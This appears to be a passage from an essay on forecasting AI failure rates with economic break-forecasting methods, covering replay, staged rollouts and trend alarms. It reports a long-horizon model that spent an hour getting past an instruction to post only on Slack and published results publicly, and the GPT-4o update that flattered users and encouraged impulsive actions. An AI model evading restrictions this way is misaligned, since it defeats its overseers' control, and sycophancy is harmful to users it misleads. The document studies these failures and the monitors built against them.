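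### Failures with no past series

All the economic methods need a series of past measurements, but a new ability can cause a failure that nobody has measured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During this limited and monitored use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured.

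Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but the new model often kept trying. In one task, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public upload. The model spent an hour getting past the restriction, a step where earlier models had given up, and then published the results.

Longer work can raise a failure rate even if the model is no more likely to misbehave at any one step. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success. A model that tries ten times succeeds 10% of the time, and one that tries 100 times succeeds 63% of the time. A persistence forecast based on a model that gives up early would be far too low for a model that keeps trying, and so would an estimate from a test that ends after ten attempts.

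OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole tasks, since a series of steps can cause harm even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

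The replay is useful evidence about known problems, but it doesn't forecast how often new ones will appear. OpenAI selected the tasks, like the Challenging Prompts, because they had gone wrong. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure can also leave no past data to forecast from because nobody has been measuring it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

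OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, and the company chose to rely on the positive results.

The trial with real users didn't prevent the mistake, even though it tested the new model on live requests. It used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The update had also added those ratings to the training signals, so the trial relied on a measure that may have contributed to the problem.

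Even a record of earlier updates might not have helped. The update combined several changes, including the new use of ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. A forecaster who added up their separate effects would have missed any effect of combining the changes.

The live series was also very short, because the sycophantic model ran for only about three days before OpenAI first corrected it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A forecast of the model's sycophancy rate for the following month would have been useless.

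OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. But measuring a behaviour doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In the GPT-5 study, the simulation predicted a rate of emotional reliance on the chatbot of 10.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 32.1, up from 12.6 in GPT-5.2.

### What developers can do that economists can't

A developer knows the release date and has the new model before the public does. Running that model on old conversations shows how it behaves under conditions close to live use. Economists have no comparable way to test how this year's households would behave in next year's economy.

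*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) lists six conditions for forecasting a break accurately. The break must be predictable, there must be information relevant to predicting it, and that information must be available when the forecast is made. The forecaster also needs a suitable form of statistical model, and must be able to select it and estimate it before the break. Economists often lack the relevant information. When the break is a change in an AI model's behaviour, the developer has that information, and deployment simulation avoids the last three conditions because it doesn't require a fitted statistical model.

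Replay therefore lets forecasters measure part of a break that would otherwise be unknown. The scaled forecast, which multiplies the previous production rate by the change measured in replay, follows Hendry and Mizon's method of adding an estimated effect to a robust forecast. The published GPT-5 rates allow a test of their rule. Across three releases and nine categories of disallowed content, the measured change had the right sign and was less than twice the true change in 18 of 27 cases, and in those cases scaling was more accurate than repeating the previous rate.

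The 18 include 12 of the 13 cases in which the production rate changed by at least 1.5x, but only 6 of the other 14. This suggests that replay helps most when the release is a break, though a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much.

The Lucas critique still applies to the requests, because the people who wrote them had learned what the old model could and couldn't do. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden expansion in what models can do.

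A gradual release can help with this. If a developer gives the new model to a random 1% of users first, the break happens for them before it happens for everyone else, and the developer can use their data to forecast the rate for the remaining users. On a service with 10 million responses a day, 1% provides 100,000 responses on the first day, enough for an alarm to catch most doublings of a rate of 10 per 100,000. The developer must also grade the right behaviour, as the GPT-4o case shows. Even then, early data can't show how people will use the model once they know it better.

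At a release, a developer doesn't need to search past data for the date of the break and has little reason to extrapolate a trend from earlier models. Using past launches to estimate the size of a shift helps only for features that replay can't imitate. The developer still needs the persistence forecast as a benchmark, since it scored better than deployment simulation across the 20 categories.

Economic methods are most useful between releases, when the model stays the same and weekly rates accumulate. During that time, users, websites and outside tools can change without notice, much as an economy does. Alarms can detect these changes, or breaks, and smoothing or an intercept correction can move the forecast to the new level. Since forecasters will probably fail to predict many breaks, *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* recommends modelling them as they happen.

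In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry propose a method for breaks that keep growing. The warning sign is a run of forecast errors in the same direction, each larger than the last. Suppose the forecast stays at 10 per 100,000 and the weekly rates are 12, 14, 17 and 21. The errors are then 2, 4, 7 and 11. If the rate had jumped once and stayed there, the errors would have been similar in size. The forecaster first corrects for each error separately, then replaces these corrections with a fitted trend.

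If nothing has changed and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of four positive errors in increasing order is 1 in 384. With 20 categories, the chance that at least one has such a run in a given four weeks is about 5%, so a developer should check a fresh sample before adding a trend to the forecast.
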